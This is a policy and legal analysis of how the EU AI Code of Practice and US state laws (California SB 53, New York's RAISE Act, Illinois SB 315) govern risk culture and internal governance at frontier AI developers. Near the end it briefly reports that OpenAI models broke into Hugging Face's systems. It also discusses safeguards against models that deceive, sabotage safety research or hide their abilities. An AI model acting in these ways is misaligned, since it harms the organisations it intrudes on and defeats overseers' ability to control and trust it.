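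The legal analysis uses three common methods of interpretation. Literal interpretation is based on the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation on the surrounding text and related laws, and teleological interpretation on the provision's purpose. The study also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter of which favours readings that give a rule practical effect.

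These methods can lead to different answers. Brackwater, for example, might ask whether it needs internal auditors. The words "if available", read literally, suggest that it does not. A systematic reading gives less support to that answer, because the same measure lists internal assurance among the responsibilities that every signatory must define, and adds "as appropriate" only for external assurance. So someone inside the company has to do the job, whatever their title. Given the purpose of assurance, that person must also be able to contradict the people they check. Proportionality affects how large the function should be, and *effet utile* counts against any reading that lets the company leave the job undone.

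The study notes how the three measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. It then sets out implementation priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist should help a company lawyer decide questions such as whether a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" counts as a member of the management body. The Code gives that title as an example, but in many American companies vice presidents do not sit on the board. Measure 8.2 has priorities but no checklist, so companies and officials will still need considerable judgement to decide what resources are "appropriate".

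Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. It is unclear whether a study counts as guidance. Even if it doesn't, a company that ignores a checklist the Commission published will find it harder to claim it didn't know what Measure 8.1 meant.

### How signatories' frameworks compare

Much of the Code had precedents in the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from Oxford University, compared the third draft with company documents and found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. It did not assess legal compliance. SaferAI's scores for the frameworks published by late 2025 suggest that the precedents for allocating responsibility were patchy.

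Among the signatories, Microsoft came closest to the Code on risk ownership, and OpenAI came closest on oversight. Assurance was weaker, and most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study did not mention internal audit.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles a second line of defence, but an advisory group does not by itself meet the Code's condition for support and monitoring, which requires an executive with responsibility for monitoring.

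Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer looks like a better fit, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If he is responsible for research in that role, the arrangement would fail the same condition as Brackwater's. Anthropic could still comply by giving the monitoring duty to another executive, or by showing that its arrangement works equally well.

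Signatories have since had to consider such questions. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an outline shows how a company interprets its obligations, which the AI Office may interpret differently.

Commitment 8 ends with Measure 8.3, on culture, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes as going beyond the formal structures. The Code also requires signatories to describe to the AI Office who is responsible for what. Google would struggle to meet this duty if it gave the Office nothing more than the "appropriate governance function" in Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. But signatories have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office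 may therefore know which executive monitors risk at a company when its customers, and possibly some of its engineers, do not.

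## The EU Code's measure on healthy risk culture, clause by clause

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to decide who monitors risk, and staff need to know who that is to raise a concern with them. Measure 8.3 is about whether staff will speak up and whether the people responsible will listen. In the edition published by the Future of Life Institute, it consists of one sentence setting out two duties, followed by seven examples of what a healthy risk culture looks like.

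### Two duties in one sentence

Under the first duty, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture". The Code's glossary does not define "promote", "healthy" or "risk culture". "Promote" suggests that signatories only have to try to bring about such a culture. The Code does not refer to the Financial Stability Board's definition of risk culture, which is the obvious place to look for one.

Under the second duty, signatories take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1, from board members to operational teams, "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Read literally, this includes outside auditors if the company has given them a role. The duty does not cover an engineer with no assigned responsibility.

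The measures only have to be appropriate, so a company does not have to guarantee that they succeed, even though the word "ensure" suggests it does. A company whose head of research keeps dismissing bad test results has a defence if it took appropriate steps to prevent this, but it would lose that defence if it knew about the problem and did nothing.

The glossary doesn't define "reasoned and balanced" either. "Reasoned" presumably means that decision-makers can use the evidence to explain why an ambiguous test result does or does not worry them. "Balanced" is harder to interpret. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. So even if a company argues that "balanced" allows executives to weigh danger against revenue, high expected sales cannot excuse an unacceptable risk.

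A better interpretation is that people should judge the evidence fairly, without explaining away alarming results or treating every oddity as a catastrophe. This fits the third example in Measure 8.3, which concerns "unbiased assessment" and "excessive" risk-taking. The recitals support both caution and limits on it. In one, signatories accept that caution matters most where data are poor. In another, they recognise the value of reducing biological risks without unduly damaging a model's usefulness in medicine.

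But each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1. As with the banks, people at a company could take a balanced approach to applying criteria that are far too lax. The AI Office would then have to challenge the criteria rather than the company's risk culture.

### What "appropriate" adds

Under the glossary's definition, an appropriate measure must be suitable and necessary. A training course on open discussion is probably not suitable if the executives who attend it lose their bonuses whenever a launch is late. A company might argue that a staff survey is not necessary because people already speak freely, but the AI Office could ask for evidence that they do.

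Providers determine best practice, so it will be a low standard if none of them does much about culture. The glossary also defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Because this definition includes governance, the AI Office could argue that methods from banks or nuclear plants count, even if no AI company uses them yet.

In the first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Signatories can defend a less advanced measure by citing another recital, which calls for proportionality. But Measure 10.1 also requires them to be able to justify choosing a particular practice if they rely on it to show compliance. For example, a company whose only culture measure is an annual speech by its chief executive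 would have to explain why that is enough.

All this applies to the second duty. The duty to promote a healthy risk culture does not contain the word "appropriate", so the company is freer to decide how much promotion is enough.

### The seven indicators

The Code calls its examples "indicators". Most describe things a company does, such as sending a notice, but the fourth and fifth partly describe results.

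| Indicator | Evidence that would show it | How to satisfy it only on paper | How firmly an outsider can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tone from the top | Leaders explain the safety framework to staff and accept delays because of it | Send one all-staff email with the framework attached | The email is easy to verify, the leaders' commitment is not |
| 2. Open challenge | Records of objections, the replies and any decisions that changed | Add a handbook sentence that anyone may object | Moderately, if the company records dissent |
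| 3. Incentives and independence | Bonus terms, promotions, shareholdings and reporting lines | Pay a small safety bonus beside large rewards for launches | Fairly firmly, from contracts and pay data |
| 4. Anonymous surveys with good results | The questions, response rates and results by department | Report one flattering average | The numbers firmly, their meaning weakly |
| 5. Channels that staff use and managers act on | A log that traces reports to decisions | Close every report with a standard reply | Moderately, by following a sample of reports |
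| 6. Yearly notice of the whistleblower policy | Dated notices and a policy that staff can find | Send a notice that nobody reads | Very firmly |
| 7. No retaliation | Ratings, pay and departures of people who reported | Adopt a policy that forbids it | Individual cases fairly firmly, a general absence hardly at all |

### Tone, challenge and incentives

The Code's example of leaders setting a good tone is that they clearly communicate the company's Safety and Security Framework to staff. This would help engineers, because the company may publish only a summary of the Framework, or nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leadership commitment and incentives often affect how risk policies work in practice. An email to staff takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of commitment. A month's delay to repeat a worrying test would be much stronger evidence, although an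 outsider would have to check that the test really caused the delay.

The second indicator is "allowing clear communication and challenge" of decisions about systemic risk. "Allowing" is weak wording, because a company could meet this indicator by letting people object and then ignoring them. By contrast, NIST's idea of effective challenge requires the challenger to have enough authority to change the decision. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to tell the AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model, but not who disagreed.

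An empty record of objections could mean that nobody had an objection or that nobody dared to raise one. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If those teams attended launch meetings, they would have a better chance of telling the two cases apart, although staff might speak less freely in front of them.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it followed from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable, because almost every serious argument about a launch ends with someone disagreeing with the outcome, but a manager could also cite the policy to end a discussion too early.

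Incentives are easier to verify than attitudes. An evaluator might have a $10,000 bonus for careful testing and shares that will gain $200,000 if the next model launches on time. The company could truthfully report that it pays people for safety, but anyone who saw both figures would know that the incentive to launch on time is stronger. The indicator also mentions "sufficient independence" for staff who assess or mitigate risks. This covers more junior staff than the condition in Measure 8.1 that separates the monitoring executive from research. An evaluator whose manager runs the launch may not be independent enough, but the Code doesn't specify how much independence is sufficient.

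### A survey at Brackwater AI

The fourth indicator is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so, and understand the Framework. The Code sets no minimum response rate or score.

Brackwater AI, the invented developer whose head of research chaired its safety committee, surveys its 900 employees, and 540 (60%) reply. Of these, 459 agree with the statement "I am comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk". Brackwater tells the AI Office that 85% of its staff are comfortable raising such concerns.

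But this is only the share of people who answered. The share for the whole company could be anywhere from 51%, if none of the 360 others are comfortable, to 91%, if all of them are. People who distrust the company may well also distrust its promise of anonymity, so they are probably less likely to reply. If the people who did not answer are half as likely to be comfortable as those who did, the share for the whole company is 68%.

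The wording also makes the company look better, because most respondents have never had such a concern and are guessing how they would feel. Brackwater also asks whether they had a concern in the past year and whether they raised it. Ninety had one, and 60 of those did not raise it. The company could accurately report either that 89% of respondents had no unraised concern or that two thirds of those with a concern did not raise it.

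The most important answers may come from a very small team. Of the eight people who test Brackwater's models for biological risks, six reply, and only two of those six are comfortable raising concerns. If all six had been comfortable, the company's overall score would have risen by less than one percentage point, so the average is almost no guide to this team's answers.

Reporting the team's result separately would threaten its members' anonymity. If all six had said they were uncomfortable, their manager would know how each had answered. Brackwater therefore combines the team with a larger department, where 40 of 44 respondents are comfortable. The combined score is 84%, which looks normal. Even if the company tracked the team separately, one person changing their answer would move its score by 17 points.

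The AI Office could reduce these problems by asking for the exact questions and the response rate in each department, and by checking whether the company asks the same questions every year. An independent interviewer could speak to small teams and pass on only the themes. A short quiz would be better for the third part of the indicator than asking people whether they understand the Framework, because some will wrongly think they do.

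### Channels, notices and retaliation

The fifth indicator is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and that the company acts on reports "appropriately". The number of reports is hard to interpret, because forty in a year might mean that the company has many problems or that people trust the channel. How the company handles the reports is more informative. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for dealing with systemic risk, and its definitions cover grammatical variations of each term, so closing a ticket is not enough to count as acting "appropriately".

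Under its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to provide an update within 30 days, but the policy sets neither deadline for AI safety concerns. For these concerns, the compliance team consults experts and may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Its aim is to establish whether the right people are making decisions with enough information.

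The distinction makes sense because a dispute about whether a safeguard is strong enough may be nobody's fault. But the review mainly checks how OpenAI reached a decision. If the right executives had all the information and still made a bad decision, the team could close the case. OpenAI also lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a required test was never run may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, and therefore whether the 30-day update applies.

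The Code requires signatories to protect their models against insider threats, which by its definition can come from "disgruntled employees". Companies may monitor staff for this reason, and that monitoring could reveal who used a reporting channel anonymously. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify anonymous users of its reporting line.

After a serious incident, the AI Office could get better evidence of whether a company acts on reports. Measure 9.2 requires the company to provide a root cause analysis that covers any failures of its systemic risk mitigations. The glossary counts Commitment 8 among these, as a governance mitigation. The analysis should therefore arguably include any internal warning that managers ignored, although the company writes it itself.

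The sixth indicator, annual notice of the whistleblower policy, is the easiest to verify and probably the least informative, because a reader can check what the company has promised but not whether employees believe it. The company must also make the policy readily available, for example on its website, as OpenAI (2026) did when it published its revised policy on 12 January.

The seventh indicator, the most detailed, covers retaliation, including termination, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. It protects "any person" who discloses information that they obtained through work for the signatory and have reasonable grounds to believe is true. This should include contractors.

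The indicator covers only people who publish information or give it to the authorities, not those who tell their manager. AIWI, which advises AI staff considering whether to report a concern, cites research by Kohn and colleagues on American federal whistleblower laws. They found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases. This suggests that the indicator leaves out most of the people who need protection, though they may still have rights under EU whistleblower law, which the Code leaves intact. The figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because far more people may report internally.

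OpenAI's policy is broader than the indicator in protecting people who raise concerns internally in good faith, but it appears narrower on public disclosure. It lists leaks of confidential information to the media as potential misconduct, and according to its EU appendix, the law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. The Code's indicator includes "publishing" without these limits, although its wording is awkward enough that a lawyer could argue it covers only disclosures to authorities.

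The two texts also differ on performance reviews. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", whereas the Code lists negative evaluations as a form of retaliation. If a researcher gets a poor rating a month after filing a report, the dispute will be about whether the feedback was honest. Earlier ratings and the manager's messages could help settle it.

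### Examples, "and/or" and the missing presumption

A signatory does not have to show any of the seven indicators. They are only "examples", and the last two are joined by "and/or". The drafters chose not to make the list in Measure 8.3 compulsory, unlike the one in Measure 8.2. Under Measure 8.2, the allocation of resources "will include" four kinds of resource, and according to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum.

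Measure 8.3 gives companies less certainty than Measure 8.1 because it has no equivalent presumption. Even if a company presented evidence for all seven indicators, the AI Office could conclude that its risk culture was unhealthy, for example because internal messages showed executives mocking people who filed reports. A company that showed none of the seven could still argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways, such as monthly meetings where teams discuss their own near misses.

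One view is that this makes Measure 8.3 empty. Almost any company can point to some training or a speech, and nobody can say in advance how much more the measure requires. Regulators and courts are usually reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule it could not have understood beforehand. The drafters also reduced the separate commitment on retaliation to an example, which offers some support for this view.

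The other view is that vague wording allows the duty to grow. In one recital, signatories recognise that purposive interpretation is "particularly important" for keeping the chapter effective and future-proof as AI changes. The definition of "appropriate" also supports this view. If several developers start to survey their safety teams every year and show the results to the board, the survey becomes best practice, and a company without one will need a good explanation. The drafting history supports this view too, because the second draft only encouraged a healthy risk culture and the later texts require it.

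The second view is more convincing for procedures than for culture itself. The AI Office can reasonably expect surveys, reporting deadlines and protection for internal reports as these become common, but it will find it much harder to show that a company with all of them still has an unhealthy culture.

Even on the first view, the measure imposes some obligations. A company that took no steps would breach it, and a company whose leaders ordered managers to punish anyone who challenged a launch would very probably breach it too.

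The European Commission's October 2026 study describes Measure 8.3 as a requirement, which suggests it is more than an aspiration. CSET uses the softer word "expected". The Commission's study analyses Measure 8.3 in less depth than Measure 8.1 and includes no checklist for it, so companies have less guidance on the vaguer of the two measures.

The study's use of practices from other safety-critical industries may matter more. If the AI Office accepts those practices as state-of-the-art governance, it will have a standard that AI companies cannot lower by all doing little.

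### What signatories have published

There is little public evidence of how signatories carry out Measure 8.3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers six companies that signed the Safety and Security chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Their median score for risk culture was 17.5%. The scores are for the companies' general safety frameworks as of late 2025, so they do not show what the companies have since told the AI Office.

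OpenAI published more about its compliance with the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which appeared on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The document describes the company's testing, system cards, outside experts, safety frameworks and security work. It does not mention risk culture, staff surveys or the Raising Concerns Policy, even though that policy is the company's best public evidence for several of the indicators.

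The omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's culture, because such accounts leave out other things too. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it did not list responsibility for risk management among the topics covered, although the framework has a whole section on it. Still, the July account suggests that OpenAI did not consider culture one of the main things to tell Europeans about its compliance.

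OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. Its table of contents has a heading for responsibility but none for risk culture. METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the point of view of a hypothetical developer and released it for anyone to copy. Both the August and November versions have a section called "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", next to those on responsibilities and resources.

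METR did not intend its model document as an ideal, and wrote in the November version that it did not believe the document was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Still, a separate section contains specific promises that employees and regulators can check.

METR's November version includes a key showing which parts of the text the Code requires. METR reads the Code as requiring a Framework to describe how the company will comply with Commitments 2 to 6, which cover risk assessment, safety and security. It treats processes under Commitments 7 to 10, and therefore risk culture, as not directly required. This reading is doubtful because Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the company's measures for mitigating systemic risk, which, according to the glossary, include governance measures under Commitments 7 to 10.

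If the glossary settles the question, every signatory must give the AI Office at least a high-level description, unredacted, of how it promotes a healthy risk culture. Each signatory must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its Framework, and identify any lapses and the reasons for them. If Brackwater wrote in its Framework that it would survey its safety teams every year and then skipped a year, it would have to include the lapse in its assessment.

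## 2025 and 2026: laws that require published frameworks and internal governance

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state enacted the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under it, Brackwater AI could face a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping a staff survey that its published framework promised. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

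Each of the three laws requires a company to describe its internal governance publicly and allows penalties if the company doesn't act as it described. This makes the laws relevant to safety culture and risk culture, although none of them mentions either.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, covers two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework. Other frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

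The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

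A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. Most concern how it handles risks, including through thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and cybersecurity. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

This is the only governance clause in SB 53's list, and the company chooses the practices. It could set up a board committee, appoint a risk officer or hold a weekly meeting of team leaders. The EU Code sets conditions for the presumption of conformity, including an executive who monitors risk and does not run research. SB 53 has no equivalent, and it doesn't require training, staff surveys or a way to challenge a launch. It does protect some staff who report dangers.

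The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow the framework.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

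### How a company's own words become a legal duty

Suppose Brackwater has $600 million in revenue and has trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its published framework states that the vice president for safety must approve every release in writing. SB 53 requires Brackwater to comply with that framework, even though the act itself doesn't require a vice president for safety or written approvals. If Brackwater releases a model without the approval, it breaks the law, even if the model is harmless.

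The California attorney general could then sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If Brackwater also announced that it had followed its framework, that statement could be a second violation. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it might protect the announcement if the spokesperson had reasonably relied on a mistaken record, but it would not excuse the missing approval.

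This is a big change from the Seoul commitments, under which a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. It also partly answers the old objection that culture provisions are too vague to enforce. The legislature did not have to define good governance, because each company supplies the details and the court compares them with what the company did.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer that just exceeds the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The expected penalty is what matters in Coglianese and Lazer's model. If the attorney general has a one in four chance of discovering and proving the violation, the expected penalty is at most $250,000, while releasing a model a week early might be worth millions.

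The total fine could be higher, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company commits to monthly risk meetings in its framework and holds none for a year, the maximum might be $1 million or $12 million. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal messages, which could worry executives more than the fine.

### Why the law may reward vague words

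Brackwater's lawyers might suggest replacing the sentence about written approval with "appropriate leaders review relevant results before major releases". The new sentence would still describe an approach to governance, but it would be very hard to violate. To show a violation, the attorney general would have to prove that the leaders were not appropriate or that the results they missed were relevant.

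SB 53 allows this kind of change. Brackwater must publish the new wording with a justification, but the act sets no standard for the quality of the justification. Companies have 30 days to publish, so one might weaken its framework, release a model under the new terms and tell the public afterwards. The rule still improves on 2025 practice, when xAI and Google DeepMind softened their frameworks without clear reasons.

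According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required a safety protocol "in specific detail" and, from 2030, a yearly independent audit of whether the company had substantially complied with it. The legislature dropped both requirements. An audit would not have prevented vague promises, but the auditor could have reported that a promise was too vague to check.

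Companies' safety frameworks were often vague before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The study concluded that the frameworks were more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding companies accountable from outside. It also said that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear".

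We therefore can't blame the law for the vagueness, although it gives companies a new reason to keep their frameworks vague. But a company violates the law if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and the attorney general could argue that one empty sentence does not describe practices that "ensure implementation". Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes. The attorney general's argument is probably strong against a framework that omits governance, and much weaker against one that covers it briefly.

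### New York asks for detail

New York similarly softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments bring the act close to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

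The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

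New York made one useful change to the Californian text. The amendments in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) require a framework to describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The governance clause is otherwise the same. Brackwater's sentence about "appropriate leaders" might satisfy California's requirement, but it does not seem to describe anything in detail. Because most companies will probably want a single framework for the whole country, New York's wording could also improve the frameworks Californians read.

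New York's act does not require a responsible officer. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with three contacts, the first of whom receives official inquiries. That person could be a junior lawyer with no influence over model releases. The developer must also list its main owners, but it does not have to identify who can stop a release.

The more important difference may be the regulator. New York is creating an office for the act inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and therefore knows about risk officers, internal audit and risk culture. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might require companies to report who is responsible for each part of the framework. A rule requiring companies to appoint an independent risk officer would be harder to defend, because the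 act requires them to describe their governance but does not prescribe it.

### Illinois asks an auditor to look at who has power

The Illinois law comes closest to addressing how a company operates internally. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements to publish and follow a framework and to have annual independent audits begin a year later.

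The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same subjects for the framework as California's law, including internal governance, but differs on the audit report. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation.

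The British guidance of 2023 suggested naming individuals, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities. In Illinois, an auditor has to consider empowerment, meaning whether senior staff have the power to do their job. This is important because a named person may have no influence.

Suppose Brackwater's vice president for safety asked to delay three launches in 2028, and the chief executive overruled each request within an hour. An auditor who checked only the organisation chart would find a designated senior person, but one who read the emails might conclude that the person had no real power. A better test would be to trace a few disagreements from start to finish and check who supplied the evidence and whether the vice president could take the dispute to the board. The three refusals do not prove a lack of power, since the requests may have been weak, but an hour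 is very little time to consider a request to delay a launch.

The act does not specify how an auditor should test this, and it does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper (2026) points out. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those for frontier AI safety are still at an early stage. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about Brackwater.

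The rules on the auditor's independence and access are fairly strong. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety, and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with ISO certifiers, and may insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take few notes.

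The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the public will learn more than it does from an ISO certificate. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy. Whether the attorney general can demand the full report is less clear. One clause gives the state access to the report "with redactions", but another exempts any unredacted version the state holds from public disclosure, which suggests that the legislature expected officials to have some unredacted copies.

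Illinois can fine a developer for failing to get an audit, but not simply because the audit is critical. If the auditor finds that Brackwater's vice president is powerless, the company has committed a violation only if this also breaches the act or its own framework, for example because the framework promised the vice president a veto. Otherwise, Brackwater can publish the criticism and continue as before. But customers, journalists and employees would have an independent account of who holds power at the company, which neither California nor New York requires.

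### The four questions, state by state

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound by the governance clause? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same developers as in California |
| What counts as a breach? | No framework, one that omits governance, or conduct that contradicts it | The same, or a description without enough detail | The same as California, or no annual audit |
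| Who can obtain the evidence? | The attorney general, through an investigation or lawsuit | The attorney general, and a state office that can add reporting rules | The attorney general, and an independent auditor every year |
| What follows from a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
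| Must the company name a responsible officer? | No | No, only contacts for official inquiries | No, but the auditor assesses the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff |

California's SB 53 is weakest on the third question. It gives officials no right to inspect a developer or sit in on its meetings. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and must keep any information they redact from published documents for five years. But officials won't learn from a summary that the risk officer refused to sign the assessment. The attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee to know what to look for.

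Incident reports will not fill this gap, because most of the events SB 53 counts as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A company that skipped its own approval process would have nothing to report if no harm resulted.

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect in January 2026. For AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree, operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. An operator with no such system would clearly be in breach, but the duty concerns processes, and the act does not require a culture in which staff can object. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the order matters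 far more than the fine. Binding law of any kind is unusual outside the countries where the leading developers are based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22% of the provisions it studied, which included the EU's, were in binding law.

### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

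The dispute was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

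OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked such autonomy, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

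The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the top scores in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The case shows that much may depend on how a company interprets its own words. If courts accept any plausible reading, a developer benefits from every ambiguity it wrote into its framework. It would be better for courts to interpret unclear promises against the company that drafted them, as they often do with contracts. SB 53 doesn't specify either approach, though its instruction to interpret the act liberally gives the attorney general an argument for the stricter one. The attorney general could also ask whether the "clarification" was a material change, which would have required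 a revised framework and a published justification.

The dispute also shows why internal governance matters to enforcement. OpenAI argued in part that an internal group had judged the model insufficiently autonomous. Although the alleged breach concerned a technical safeguard, an investigator assessing that defence would want to ask about risk culture: what evidence the group saw, whether anyone disagreed, and whether the members felt free to delay the launch.

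The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 set a very low minimum standard because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but by August 2026 it wanted the law to go further (Fortune, 2026). This was a month after OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. We can't judge whether the stricter rules would be good from OpenAI's motive.

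### What attorneys general have done

Much of the visible action by state attorneys general has relied on older, broader laws. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (February 2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating xAI over non-consensual sexual images, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. But a team that understands AI would also help the office enforce SB 53.

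On 3 August, fifteen other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. They said that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). None of the signatories were from California, New York or Illinois, the states that enforce the three frontier AI laws.

The letter listed eleven kinds of evidence for OpenAI to preserve. One was all material about "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" on additional safeguards for model testing, including more human monitoring. Another was material on staff who were involved in the events or knew about them. If OpenAI's employees asked for better monitoring and managers refused, those messages could become evidence in court. Investigators need such records to examine risk culture, and demanding their preservation did not require a clause about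 culture.

However, the states need a subpoena or a lawsuit to read the documents they demanded that OpenAI preserve. The prospect of either may discourage staff from writing frank warnings, although the letter tried to limit this by demanding that OpenAI take no adverse action against anyone for protected whistleblowing.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the accusations include making deceptive safety claims.

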